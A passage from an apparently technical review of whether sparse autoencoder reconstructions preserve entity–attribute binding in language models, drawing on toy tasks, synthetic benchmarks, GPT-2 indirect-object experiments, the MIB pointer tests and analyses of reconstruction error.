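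*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues more generally that a complete explanation of a latent must account for how strongly it activates, or show that the strength doesn't matter. Evidence from broader text suggests that strength often matters. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs and related networks on SmolLM2, a family of small language models, and forced every latent to be either 0 or 1. This increased both the reconstruction error and the model's loss after a splice. In one layer, some binary latents fired on more than half of tokens, whereas no ordinary latent fired on more than a tenth. Quirke and colleagues suspect that these frequent latents took over information that weak activations would otherwise carry.

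That information may have nothing to do with order or pairing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) also mentions a finding that turning latents into on-or-off values improves probes trained on them. The two results are compatible, because many probing tasks, such as detecting spam, ask only whether something is present in a text. An on-or-off value can be enough for those tasks even if it loses the information about which of two tokens came first.

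### From toy tasks to broad text

The address SAE's reconstruction task was unusually easy. It was trained only on commas that end a fact, and only 100,000 different facts are possible. If all were equally common, the model would have seen each one about a thousand times during its own training. On the web, a text may pair a particular Bob with London once, and most tokens have no such pairing to store. The toy result therefore cannot show whether an SAE trained on broad text would keep a binding signal that is rare or small compared with everything else.

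The caution about F1 scores carries over to larger models more readily, because a perfect entity latent's score on a joint address depends on how many relations each entity appears with, not on model size.

Latents may be messy for a different reason in pretrained models, though. The address SAE probably had more active latents than it needed, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few. In their artificial data, when too few latents were active, each one absorbed parts of other features that tended to occur with its own. In a pretrained model, a latent for "second in the list" might then also contain part of a feature for lists of names. Its direction would no longer isolate the order, and changing its value could alter both features at once.

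Pretrained models may also find facts differently. The toy model finds a fact by the identity of its entity and relation, whereas larger models also use the order of the pairs. The magnitude code also comes from a restricted copying task, and *Order by Scale* leaves the search for it in large language models to future work. Researchers could start with short lists of people and cities, gradually change a latent's value instead of only switching it off, and check whether the model swaps the two cities while still ranking both above all others.

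## Data whose correct features are known

The address SAE was hard to grade because there were two candidate lists of correct features, the 1,000 joint addresses and the 110 parts, and its grade depended on which list was used. Other researchers fix the list in advance. Some write sentences from a template, so every sentence fills the same few slots. Others make artificial activations by adding up directions they chose, which gives an exact list of features but involves no language model.

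### Fillers and roles

Zhang and McCoy derived their SAE from sums of filler-role products $f \otimes r$, known as tensor product representations. Paul Smolensky proposed them in 1990 as a way to represent structure in a vector. For example, a filler can be a word, and its role can be a grammatical role such as "subject".

Take "the actor will see the chef", leaving out the verb. Let the actor be (1, 0), the chef (0, 1), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0.6, 0.8). Then

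$$f_{actor} \otimes r_{subj} + f_{chef} \otimes r_{obj} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

"The chef will see the actor" gives the same two rows in the opposite order, so the formula distinguishes the sentences. To find the subject, we multiply by the vector that singles out its role, here (1, −0.75):

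$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.75 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is the actor. The encoder of a latent for "actor as subject" has weights 1 and −0.75 on the top row and 0 on the bottom row, so the latent's value is 1 for this sentence and 0 for the reversed one.

In this example, 20% of each matrix's squared length depends on who sees whom, and the other 80% is the same in both sentences. Each matrix has a squared length of 2, and half the difference between the two matrices has a squared length of 0.4. The 20% share equals $(1-c)/2$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity between the two role vectors, here 0.6.

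There is good evidence that language models use something like this formula. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) approximated the activations of seven language models with such sums, passed through one linear map. Replacing a model's own activations with the approximation changed its behavior very little. When they edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that "clever" was the object's adjective instead of the subject's, the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

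### Standard SAEs on template sentences

Zhang and McCoy generated 29,645 sentences like "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations as subject or object and five verbs. The 159 correct concepts are each occupation as subject, each occupation as object, and each verb. They studied three embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector, and three language models, from which they took the activation at the final period.

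They compared standard top-k SAEs with two other kinds. A supervised SAE has one latent per concept and is trained to make each latent respond to its assigned concept. A constructed SAE takes its encoder weights from the tensor formula, as in the example above.

| Model | Variance explained, top-k | Quality, top-k | Quality, supervised | Quality, constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 98.0% | 72.52% | 99.99% | 99.77% |
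| EmbeddingGemma | 98.9% | 92.63% | 97.26% | 99.98% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 97.9% | 80.84% | 99.40% | 99.53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 94.11% | 99.78% | 94.92% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 98.4% | 93.97% | 99.85% | 99.32% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% | 97.94% | 99.45% | 99.92% |

"Quality" is the probability that a latent has a higher value on a random sentence with its concept than on a random sentence without it, averaged over the latents. A tie counts as half. For the top-k SAEs, Zhang and McCoy matched each latent to the concept it fit best on the training sentences, then scored the latent on new sentences.

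A latent can get a high score on this measure without separating roles. Suppose a latent fires equally whenever the actor appears, as subject or object. Among the sentences in which the actor is not the subject, only one in 77 has the actor as object. The latent fires as strongly on those as on sentences with the actor as subject, and less strongly on the rest, so its quality for "actor as subject" is about 99.35%. That is higher than the average of every top-k SAE in the table, so those averages are not evidence that standard latents separate the roles. The supervised SAE for ModernBERT, however, averages 99.99%, which is possible only if very few of its latents ignore the role.

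Low scores are ambiguous too. The top-k SAE for ModernBERT had 1,024 latents for 159 concepts. A latent that never fires scores 50%, and one that fires only on a tenth of the sentences with the actor as subject scores 55%. An SAE could therefore represent the roles in many narrow latents and still have a low average score. Zhang and McCoy also selected the language models' SAEs by quality on held-out sentences, but the embedding models' SAEs by balance of sparsity and reconstruction. This difference may explain part of the gap between the two groups.

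The explained variance is better evidence that the pairing survives, because the roles could make up a large part of the variance in these sentences. In Qwen3-8B, the tensor formula explains 71% of the variance. If the nouns supply all of that and the role vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, as in the example, role information is 14% of the variance. An SAE with an FVU of 0.029 can then lose at most 21% of the role information. The limit falls to 8% if the role vectors are perpendicular, but with a cosine similarity of 0.95 the SAE could lose all of the role information. Zhang and McCoy do not report the cosine similarity.

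Reconstruction was also easy here. The template always puts the subject before the object, and the SAEs trained only on such sentences, with 200 passes over about 23,700 of them. Two of the language models' SAEs had 128 active latents for sentences with only three concepts. An SAE trained on web text would have far fewer active latents relative to what each activation contains, and its training data would rarely include these nouns in these roles.

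Nobody spliced the SAE reconstructions into the models. Doing so would have shown little, because the language models' activations came from the last layer. Later tokens cannot read a last-layer activation, so it affects only the prediction of the token right after the period. Zhang and McCoy ran patching experiments at other layers and tokens, using prompts that restate the sentence in the passive and leave the model to supply the original subject. In OLMo 2 13B, patches computed from the tensor formula had almost the same effects as ordinary patches (r = 0.9998). But the formula supplied only the difference between two subjects, which the researchers applied to a real activation, and the experiments did not test whether an SAE reconstruction preserves the pairing.

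Zhang and McCoy also fitted the formula to embedding-model vectors for sentences in which certain nouns, such as "professor", never appeared as subject, and others never appeared as object. On sentences with the missing noun-role pairs, the formula explained 95% of the variance, compared with 97% on familiar pairs. The formula can build "professor as subject" from its parts, but an SAE with one latent per pair has no latent for a pair absent from its training data. This points to a weakness of ordinary dictionaries, although the experiment did not include SAEs.

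### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

Korznikov and colleagues ran a harsher test on artificial data. They made each activation, a vector of 100 numbers, by adding up about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching how the data were made.

When every feature was equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK leaves training less room to find other solutions because it limits the number of active latents for each activation, while BatchTopK limits only the average.

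They then let the frequencies vary, from about three activations per million to six per hundred. All four SAE types they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. This case is closer to binding in ordinary text, where a feature marking "second in the list" would be rare.

An SAE can explain most of the variance with wrong directions because, with 3,200 directions crowded into 100 dimensions, it can usually find 20 that add up to something near its target. The same happens to a lesser degree in a real model, Gemma 2 2B, where a JumpReLU SAE with a fixed random decoder still explained 58% of the variance.

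Conversely, a feature without its own latent may still partly survive, because other latents can combine to reproduce some of it. Korznikov and colleagues' result is strong evidence that good reconstruction does not guarantee a latent for each feature. But they scored only the directions, so it is weak evidence about whether a model could still use the reconstruction.

Crowding among the features may also have contributed to BatchTopK's near-total failure. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a feature's closest neighbor typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.36. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, which lowers the typical similarity to about 0.15. They estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would need a billion features to reach even 0.15. The features in their test are correlated and form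 hierarchies, such as "dog" under "animal".

BatchTopK did about as well as JumpReLU on this test. The Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested parts of its dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own, did best, with a mean F1 of about 0.88. Supervised probes for the 4,096 most frequent features reached 0.974. But the SAEs had only 4,096 latents, so at least three quarters of the features had no latent of their own, and an average over latents leaves those features out.

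### New combinations of known concepts

A text that puts Bob in London combines familiar parts in a new way. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested how SAEs handle new combinations, again with artificial activations. One target feature appeared only alongside features from the first half of a list during training, and only alongside features from the second half in the test. A simple classifier then predicted from the SAE's latents whether the target's value was above 0.5. A latent that mixes the target with features from the first half works well in training but fails in the test, where those features no longer appear with the target.

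The task is solvable with the right dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave FISTA the true directions as its dictionary, and the algorithm searched for a good sparse combination of them separately for each activation. The classifier then reached about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, whether there were 50 features or 10,000. By contrast, SAE latents gave no consistent advantage over a linear probe on the raw activations.

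To find out which part of the SAE was responsible, the researchers kept its trained dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. This hardly improved feature recovery because the dictionary's directions were wrong. A classical method that alternates between FISTA and dictionary updates did much better with up to 500 features, where the classifier's accuracy on new combinations was 92%, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With 5,000 features, the classical method also learned poor directions.

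The encoder still affects which dictionary training finds. TopK and BatchTopK differ only in how they select active latents, yet one recovered nearly every feature and the other almost none. A more powerful encoder can even make the dictionary worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. These SAEs reconstructed the data best but learned poor latents. As the features overlapped more, the reconstructions improved further, but the latents matched the true features less well. The extra flexibility apparently let the SAEs exploit accidental overlaps between directions.

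The limit on active latents could also cause the loss of binding information. In the toy example about Alice and Bob, the dictionary contained the mark exactly, and the SAE lost it only because it could keep just one latent. An experimenter could separate these causes in a pretrained model by running FISTA on an existing SAE's dictionary. If FISTA recovered the pairing with the same number of active latents, the encoder caused the loss. If it needed one or two more, the limit was too tight. If it needed dozens, the dictionary probably has no direction for the pairing, because almost any large dictionary can reproduce an activation with enough active latents.

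Barin-Pacela and colleagues could compare the methods on real activations only in ordinary text classification. In Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy was 95.8% for their classical method, 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a linear probe. They note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language. The template sentences with missing noun-role pairs could serve as a small benchmark of this kind if someone trained SAEs on them.

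An SAE could also represent combinations directly by multiplying its latents. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the usual encoder but adds products of two and three latent values to the decoder, so that "star" and "coffee" together can contribute a direction for "Starbucks" that neither contributes alone. Across four language models, this raised the average F1 for classifying text from a single latent by about 8%, with similar reconstruction error. The strength of the learned interactions was almost uncorrelated with how often two latents fired together (r = 0.06), and adding the directions of a latent pair to GPT-2 small steered its output toward the combined concept. None of these tests involves identifying which attribute belongs to which entity in a text. The products are also symmetric, so "duck" times "capybara" is the same number whichever animal is on top. A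 product could help only if one of its latents already represented a role or a place in the list.

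## Reconstructions placed inside pretrained models

The most direct experiment appears not to have been published. It would splice SAE reconstructions into a pretrained language model, ask which attribute a text gave to which entity, and compare the drop in accuracy with the damage to the model's other abilities. The experiment could be run on Gemma 2 2B, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the layers and tokens where that model carries its pairing signals, and Gemma Scope includes SAEs for it. But researchers who study binding have worked on original activations, and those who splice in reconstructions have mostly measured the model's loss on ordinary text.

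The closest evidence comes from two 2024 studies of GPT-2 Small (about 117 million parameters) on the indirect object identification task.

### A task about two names

A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. John, the subject, appears twice. Prompts vary in which name comes first.

This is not quite a binding task, because the names have no attributes that need to be matched to them. The answer is the name that occurs once, which can be found from the unordered collection {Mary, John, John}. Swapping the first two names doesn't change the answer, but swapping Paris and London in the text about Alice and Bob does.

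But GPT-2 Small does use order to find the answer. Both studies start from an earlier account of its attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" is a repeat and write two signals at its second occurrence, one for which name it is and one for where it appeared before. Heads in layers 7 and 8 carry both signals to the last token. Heads in layers 9 to 11 then attend away from John and copy the other name. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) points out that with only two names, the position signal needs one binary value. The position signal plays much the same role as the +0.5 or −0.5 mark in the toy example.

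The task therefore tests whether a reconstruction preserves a small order signal that the model uses for retrieval. The test is lenient because the model could lose the position signal and still answer from the name signal.

### Which layers tolerate a splice

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on the attention output of every layer of GPT-2 Small. They replaced one layer's output at a time with its reconstruction and measured the average logit difference between the two names. Replacing the output of any of layers 1 to 6 left the difference about the same, while replacing that of layer 0, 7 or 8 lowered it notably. Replacements in layers 9 to 11 raised it but also greatly changed the model's output probabilities, so the team concluded that they were probably breaking something. The rise could come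 from losing the output of some heads in those layers that lower the correct name's score.

The usual score on ordinary text would not have predicted this pattern. That score is the fraction of the loss recovered, relative to zeroing the layer's attention output. The next table compares it with the splice results for selected layers.

| Layer | Loss recovered on ordinary text | Logit difference between the names after the splice |
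|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | Notably lower |
| 1 | 78% | About the same |
| 6 | 82% | About the same |
| 7 | 83% | Notably lower |
| 8 | 76% | Notably lower |
| 11 | 89% | Higher, with distorted output |

Reconstructing the layer with the best score hurt task performance, while reconstructing one of the layers with the worst scores did not. Different baselines at each layer may partly explain this. Suppose that zeroing layer 0 raised the loss by 5 and zeroing layer 1 raised it by 0.1. An SAE that caused 1% of the layer 0 increase would raise the loss by 0.05, while one that caused 22% of the layer 1 increase would raise it by only 0.022. But layers 6 and 7 have nearly equal scores, and only one of their reconstructions preserves task performance. Deshpande's modified SAEs for the same model showed a milder mismatch between score and task performance.

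Kissane and colleagues also spliced reconstructions into several layers at once, grouping the layers by what their heads do and recomputing each reconstruction from the already altered activations. This worked well for the groups in layers 2 and 4 and in layers 5 and 6, but not for the groups that include layer 0 or the layers from 7 on.

They don't know why, but they suspect that the middle layers contain general features, such as "this token is a duplicate", while the late layers contain features for particular names, such as "Mary comes next". There are many more name features and each is rarer, so they are harder for an SAE to learn. This fits the theory that rare features lose the competition for latents. If it is right, the late-layer reconstructions lose the identity of the names, but it doesn't follow that they lose the order signal too. Layers 7 and 8 carry both signals, so splicing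 in a reconstruction of the whole layer can't show which one was damaged.

### Before or after "and"

At layer 5, the order signal survives and has its own latents. Hundreds of latents were active at the second "John" in at least one of 100 prompts. Kissane and colleagues set them to zero one at a time, keeping the reconstruction error in place, and found three whose removal lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2. Two of them respond to a repeated name that had earlier appeared before "and", and the third responds to one that had earlier appeared after it.

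That suggested that the position signal encodes only which side of the word "and" a name is on, not its place in the sentence. The team tested this without an SAE by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from a very different prompt. That prompt had other names, filler text at the start and more filler between the two mentions of the subject. Only the side of "and" stayed the same. The model kept 93% of its logit difference, relative to zeroing those outputs. It kept only 43% when the outputs came from a prompt that was identical except for "alongside" in place of "and". The names were unchanged in that prompt, so the name signal may account for much of what remained.

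This is good evidence that an SAE trained on web text can learn latents for an order signal that the model uses. But the case is favorable, because phrases of the form "X and Y" are far more common in ordinary text than phrases like "the seventh box in a list". Dai and colleagues found an order coordinate in Llama 2 7B that distinguished seven places, and nobody has checked whether an SAE for that model has latents for them.

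The team also looked at how the model compares the two sides, which is closer to what binding requires. They split one late head's attention to the second name into contributions from pairs of latents, one at the attending token and one at the name. Eight pairs explained 62% of the variance in the attention scores over 100 prompts, and all the terms involving a reconstruction error explained about 15%. On the name's side, the important latents respond to names that follow "and". So in this one path, the latents represent both sides of the comparison.

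### Comparison with a supervised dictionary

If a splice damages the task, the fault might lie with this particular SAE or with sparse sums in general. Makelov and colleagues separated the two by building a dictionary from labels. For each head that takes part in the task, they approximated the activation as

$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{IO} + u_{S} + u_{Pos},$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the mean activation and the other vectors stand for the indirect object's name, the subject's name and the order of the two. Each vector is an average. The one for "the subject is John", for instance, is the mean activation over all prompts with that subject, minus $\bar{a}$.

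These sums of three vectors preserved the task well when spliced into the model. SAEs trained on the task's prompts did significantly worse, though not disastrously, and SAEs trained on web text did worse still. GPT-2 Small therefore has a sparse code for the names and their order, but the SAEs did not learn one as good. However, the comparison puts the web-text SAEs at a disadvantage. Makelov and colleagues did not tune them exhaustively, most had only 2 to 12 active latents on average, and they recovered between 40 and 90% of the loss relative to mean ablation.

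They also tested whether changing a few latents could change one attribute. To reverse the order of the names, for example, they ran the model on the prompt and on a version with the names reversed. They then searched for up to $k$ latents to remove from the original activation or add from the reversed one, to bring the result as close as possible to the reversed activation. The edit succeeded if the model then made the same prediction as with the reversed activation.

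Exchanging a single vector in the supervised dictionary always gave more than 80% agreement. In the SAEs trained on the task, editing two to six latents could change the order and, to a small extent, the indirect object. The test had little power for the subject's name, because the prediction was usually right even when the activation was left alone. In the web-text SAEs, an edit often had to change 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect, and at that point it discarded nearly the whole reconstruction. The web-text SAEs did about as well as SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained on the task with directions frozen at random starting values.

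That result suggests that the order of two names is hard to find in a few latents. It is weaker evidence about what the reconstruction loses, because the edits started from the original activation and so kept everything the SAE had failed to reconstruct.

### How a larger feature hides a smaller one

In one late head, the activations represent both the indirect object's name and the subject's, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Yet the SAEs trained on the task learned latents for many individual indirect objects but few subjects. Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion.

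The vectors for the indirect objects were slightly longer than those for the subjects. To test whether this was why some subjects received no latent, the researchers subtracted a growing fraction of the indirect-object vectors from the activations and trained new SAEs on the result. The more they subtracted, the more subjects received a latent. Random vectors with the same lengths as the real ones produced a similar effect in artificial data, so the cause is unlikely to be something peculiar to names.

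The imbalance persisted over a wide range of sparsity penalties and dictionary sizes. The simple rule that a component must exceed a threshold to get a latent therefore doesn't fully explain it. Under that rule, a weaker penalty should have given both names latents.

Occlusion would matter for binding because the London token carries both the city's identity and the information that ties it to Bob, and the identity may well be the larger of the two. But Makelov and colleagues observed occlusion in the latents, by counting the names that had a matching latent (an F1 score of at least 0.5). A subject name without a matching latent could still be preserved in the reconstruction by a combination of other latents.

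By contrast, the SAEs split the order of the names in the same head over ten or more latents, although two would be enough for its two possible values. Each latent was active on a small group of prompts with the same order, and the groups had no clear meaning. Suppose ten latents divide the prompts with Mary first equally among them. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so its F1 is about 0.18, although together they identify the order perfectly. Someone who looked only for the best single latent would conclude that the order is nearly absent.

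Overfitting doesn't fully explain the splitting, because SAEs trained from different random starts, or on different prompts, found groups that were more alike than chance would predict. The training objective itself can favor splitting. Makelov and colleagues showed, in a simplified model with two clusters of activations, that an SAE with many latents can reach a lower training loss than an ideal SAE with one latent per cluster, even with unlimited data.

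### Larger models and newer SAEs

Since 2024, researchers have inserted SAEs into much larger models, but the published measurements are almost all averages over ordinary text. Delisle and Tan measured the rise in cross-entropy for nine models. They also tested their remedy, adding the dominant component back separately, on five of the nine.

| Model | Original loss | Rise with a standard SAE | Rise with the component added back |
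|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.96 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.73 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.51 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.88 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

Explained variance was again a poor guide to how much the splice degraded the model in Qwen-2.5-7B. The standard SAE explained 99.96% of the variance, but splicing in its reconstructions degraded the model more than in Gemma 2 9B. The remedy removed 44% of that degradation.

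Reconstructions have improved. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that replacing one layer of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, a rise in cross-entropy of 0.47. Delisle and Tan report a rise of 0.18 for the same model, though on different text.

Even the smallest rise in loss with a standard SAE, 0.080 for Gemma 2 9B, does not show whether the model lost all of its pairings or none. In the earlier example, reducing the model to guessing about pairings added only about 0.0006 to the average loss, less than 1% of 0.080.

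Newer designs raise the same difficulty. On two collections of ordinary text, the SAEs in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) reconstruct GPT-2 Small's activations more accurately than the alternatives tested and raise the loss less. *ReSAE* (2026) replaces four layers of Pythia-1.4B at once with SAEs designed for that purpose. These SAEs explain less of the variance than ordinary SAEs but keep the model's behavior closer to the original. With 320 active latents, the loss rose from 2.260 to 2.398.

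That last figure comes from a mode in which each SAE receives the clean activation of its layer. This would be too generous for a test of binding, because the second SAE would receive information that the first had lost. *ReSAE* also reports a sequential mode, in which each SAE receives activations already changed by the earlier splices. This mode can show whether a pairing survives several reconstructions in a row.

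Some work with SAEs in larger models cannot reveal what information is lost in reconstruction. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) looks for the latents that matter to several tasks in Gemma 2 2B. It adds the reconstruction error back at every layer, so the model's outputs do not change, whatever the SAEs miss.

Sun and colleagues list eleven pairs of latents from layers 12 to 17 of the same model, including the pair for the casino and the buyer. The meaning of these latents depends on the text, and the active latent in a pair often changed when the text moved to another topic or entity. These pairs are a promising place to look for binding, but steering a topic is very different from retrieving an attribute.

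### Pointers in a benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on the same tasks and includes a more targeted test of latents. In one multiple-choice task, the model reads "A box is brown. What color is a box?", followed by four colors lettered A to D, and must answer with the letter next to "brown". Shuffling the colors changes which letter is correct, so the task involves a pairing that exists only in the text.

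Mueller and colleagues suppose that the model first computes a pointer, which is the position of the correct option in the list, and then looks up the letter at that position. The pointer is a version of the order signal that Dai and colleagues described.

The test for the pointer runs the model on two questions and copies part of an activation from the other question's run into the original's. Suppose the right option is fourth in the original question, where the letters are A to D, and second in the other question, where its letter is Q. The model should answer B, the second letter in the original list, if the copied part is only the pointer, and Q if it is the finished answer. The score is the share of cases in which the model gives the predicted answer.

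The definition of a "part" depends on the method. With SAEs from public collections, a learned mask selects which latents to copy. Another method uses no SAE and applies a learned mask to the activation's ordinary dimensions. Distributed alignment search, a supervised method, learns new directions for each variable. The simplest baseline copies the whole vector. The next table gives each method's score in its best layer.

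| What the researchers copy | Pointer, Gemma 2 2B | Pointer, Llama 3.1 8B | Letter, Gemma 2 2B | Letter, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised directions | 93% | 91% | 97% | 100% |
| Selected ordinary dimensions | 84% | 73% | 99% | 100% |
| Selected SAE latents | 65% | 65% | 90% | 99% |
| Whole vector | 77% | 68% | 100% | 100% |

The latents trail the supervised directions by 26 to 28 points on the pointer, but by only 1 to 7 points on the letter. On a second task, made of school science questions, the gaps are 17 to 18 points for the pointer and 5 for the letter. This is the best available evidence that SAE latents isolate order information less well than other information in a model of this size.

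The letter is easy to copy in the last layer, where the model is about to output it, and this inflates every method's best score on the letter. Averaged over all layers, the latents score 19 to 26 points below the supervised directions on the pointer and 14 to 22 points below on the letter, so the contrast between the two variables is much smaller than the best scores suggest. The latents also separate the two variables to some degree. In Gemma, they average 51% on the pointer, against 44% for the whole vector.

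The scores can't fully show whether the reconstructions lose the pointer or the latents keep it but mix it with other things, because Mueller and colleagues kept the original question's reconstruction error in every SAE experiment. If part of the pointer lies in that error, that part still points to the fourth option while the copied latents point to the second.

There is a hint that reconstruction loses some of the pointer information. The mask was free to select every latent, which would have copied the other question's entire reconstruction. If the reconstruction error were harmless, this should have scored about as high as copying the whole vector. Across the two tasks and two models, the latents in their best layers scored 3 to 12 points lower on the pointer than the whole vector did. The multiple-choice task had only about 100 training questions, which could have led to a bad mask,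 but the shortfall also appears in the science task, which has more than 2,000.

However, the letter has the same shortfall of 1 to 11 points. Whether the cause is information left in the error or damage from combining one question's latents with another's error, it affects the letter about as much as the pointer. Together, the scores indicate that latents mix the pointer with other information, but not that the reconstruction loses the pointer at a higher rate than the letter.

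The benchmark also includes indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, but Mueller and colleagues did not run SAEs on it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which covers a follow-up competition, reports two new supervised methods but no new SAE results. One of the methods, which uses a small neural network during training, raised the average score for the multiple-choice pointer in Llama 3.1 8B from 77% to 81%. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods can find variables that the model doesn't have, so a supervised score isn't a perfect upper bound.

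### Facts in the weights and facts in the text

Mueller and colleagues also include part of *RAVEL* (2024), which tests whether a method can change one attribute of a city (its country, continent or language) without changing the others. For example, an experimenter might copy the continent from Tokyo's activation into Paris's and check that the model now outputs Asia as Paris's continent but still outputs French as its language.

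Testing whether reconstructions preserve known attributes of entities, such as Paris being in Europe, does not test binding. The model learned that fact during training, and it holds in almost every text that mentions Paris, so an SAE is trained on it many times. But Bob may live in Paris in one text and London in another. An SAE's latents could therefore represent everything the model has learned about Paris without representing who lives there in a given text.

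In Gemma 2 2B's best layers, SAE latents matched the ordinary dimensions on continents (72% against 71%) and languages (59% against 58%). They trailed by 9 points on countries and by 19 on the multiple-choice pointer. *RAVEL* warns more generally that the method becomes less faithful to the model as the reconstruction loss grows.

SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests, includes RAVEL and the recovered loss. Its other tests measure whether latents match known concepts, whether a language model can describe the latents, and whether removing some of the latents has a targeted effect. None covers which attribute belongs to which entity in a text.

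*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution about the recovered loss. They trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million activations, with the other settings fixed. At the small end of this range, the recovered loss was already close to its final level, but the latents were not close to their final form. In one type of SAE for Gemma 2 2B, after training on 5 million activations, only 2% of the latents closely matched a latent from the largest run. After 50 million, 29% did.

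If a mark for "second in the list" occurs at one token in 10,000, an SAE's first 5 million training activations contain about 500 examples of it, and its first 500 million contain about 50,000. The recovered loss would hardly change if the SAE learned a latent for the mark between those two points.

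## What the reconstruction error contains

Any component that an SAE drops from an activation ends up in the reconstruction error, so researchers could look for a lost pairing there without splicing anything into the model. Nobody appears to have published such a search. Existing studies examine the error in ordinary text or in a grammatical task, and one researcher has proposed that the error represents how concepts combine.

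### How much of the error a linear map predicts

Engels and colleagues measured how much of the error $e$ is a linear function of the activation $x$. They fitted the matrix $B$ that minimizes the average of $\|Bx - e\|^2$ and split the error into two parts:

$$e = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(e - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}.$$

They also computed the FVU that remains after adding the linear error back to the reconstruction,

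$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2(x,\ \hat{x} + Bx),$$

where $R^2$ is the fraction of the activation's variance that the sum explains. If an SAE has an FVU of 0.2 and $B$ predicts half of the error's variance, the nonlinear FVU is 0.1.

The experiment used 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each, run through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Dropping the first 200 tokens of each passage left about 247,000 activations, of which 150,000 were used to fit the map and the rest to test it. The linear error accounted for 15 to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and the share was smaller for SAEs with larger dictionaries or more active latents. Shrinkage explains only part of the linear error. If $B$ had only restored the length that the SAE removed, its predictions would have had a cosine similarity near 1 with $x$, but the similarity was about 0.5.

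The size of the error was easier to predict. A weighted sum of the activation's entries, fitted to $\|e\|^2$, explained 70 to 95% of its variance. Engels and colleagues suggest that this is because the error consists largely of features without a latent. If these features are perpendicular and each has a fixed strength $s_i$ when it is present, the squared length of the error is the sum of $s_i^2 $ over the features present. This equals the dot product of $x$ with $\sum_i s_i y_i$, where $y_i$ is the direction of feature $i$.

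However, the error's size can't reveal a pairing. In the toy example with one active latent, the error has length 0.5 whether the city belongs to the first person or the second, and only its direction differs.

### Where a lost pairing would appear

In that toy example, the error is the third number of the activation. A matrix that copies the third number and sets the others to zero predicts the error perfectly, so all of the lost binding is linear error. The same holds for any binding subspace that an SAE always drops, because the lost component is then a projection of the activation, and a projection is a linear map.

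An SAE that drops the mark only sometimes is different. Suppose the mark is +0.5 or −0.5, independently of everything else in the activation, and the SAE erases it at a fraction $p$ of tokens. The best linear prediction of the lost component is $p$ times the mark, which explains only a fraction $p$ of that component's variance. The three ways of losing 15% of the binding variance that came up earlier would therefore look quite different in the error:

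| What the SAE does to the mark | Share of the lost binding in the linear error |
|---|---|
| Shrinks it by 39% at every token | 100% |
| Erases it at 15% of tokens | 15% |
| Flips its sign at just under 4% of tokens | Just under 4% |

Rarity could also hide a lost mark. Suppose a mark of squared size $s^2$ occurs at a fraction $f$ of tokens, and other features, which the SAE reconstructs well, add variance $v$ along the same direction. A linear map that reads only this direction confuses the mark with the other features and predicts just

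$$\frac{f s^2}{f s^2 + v}$$

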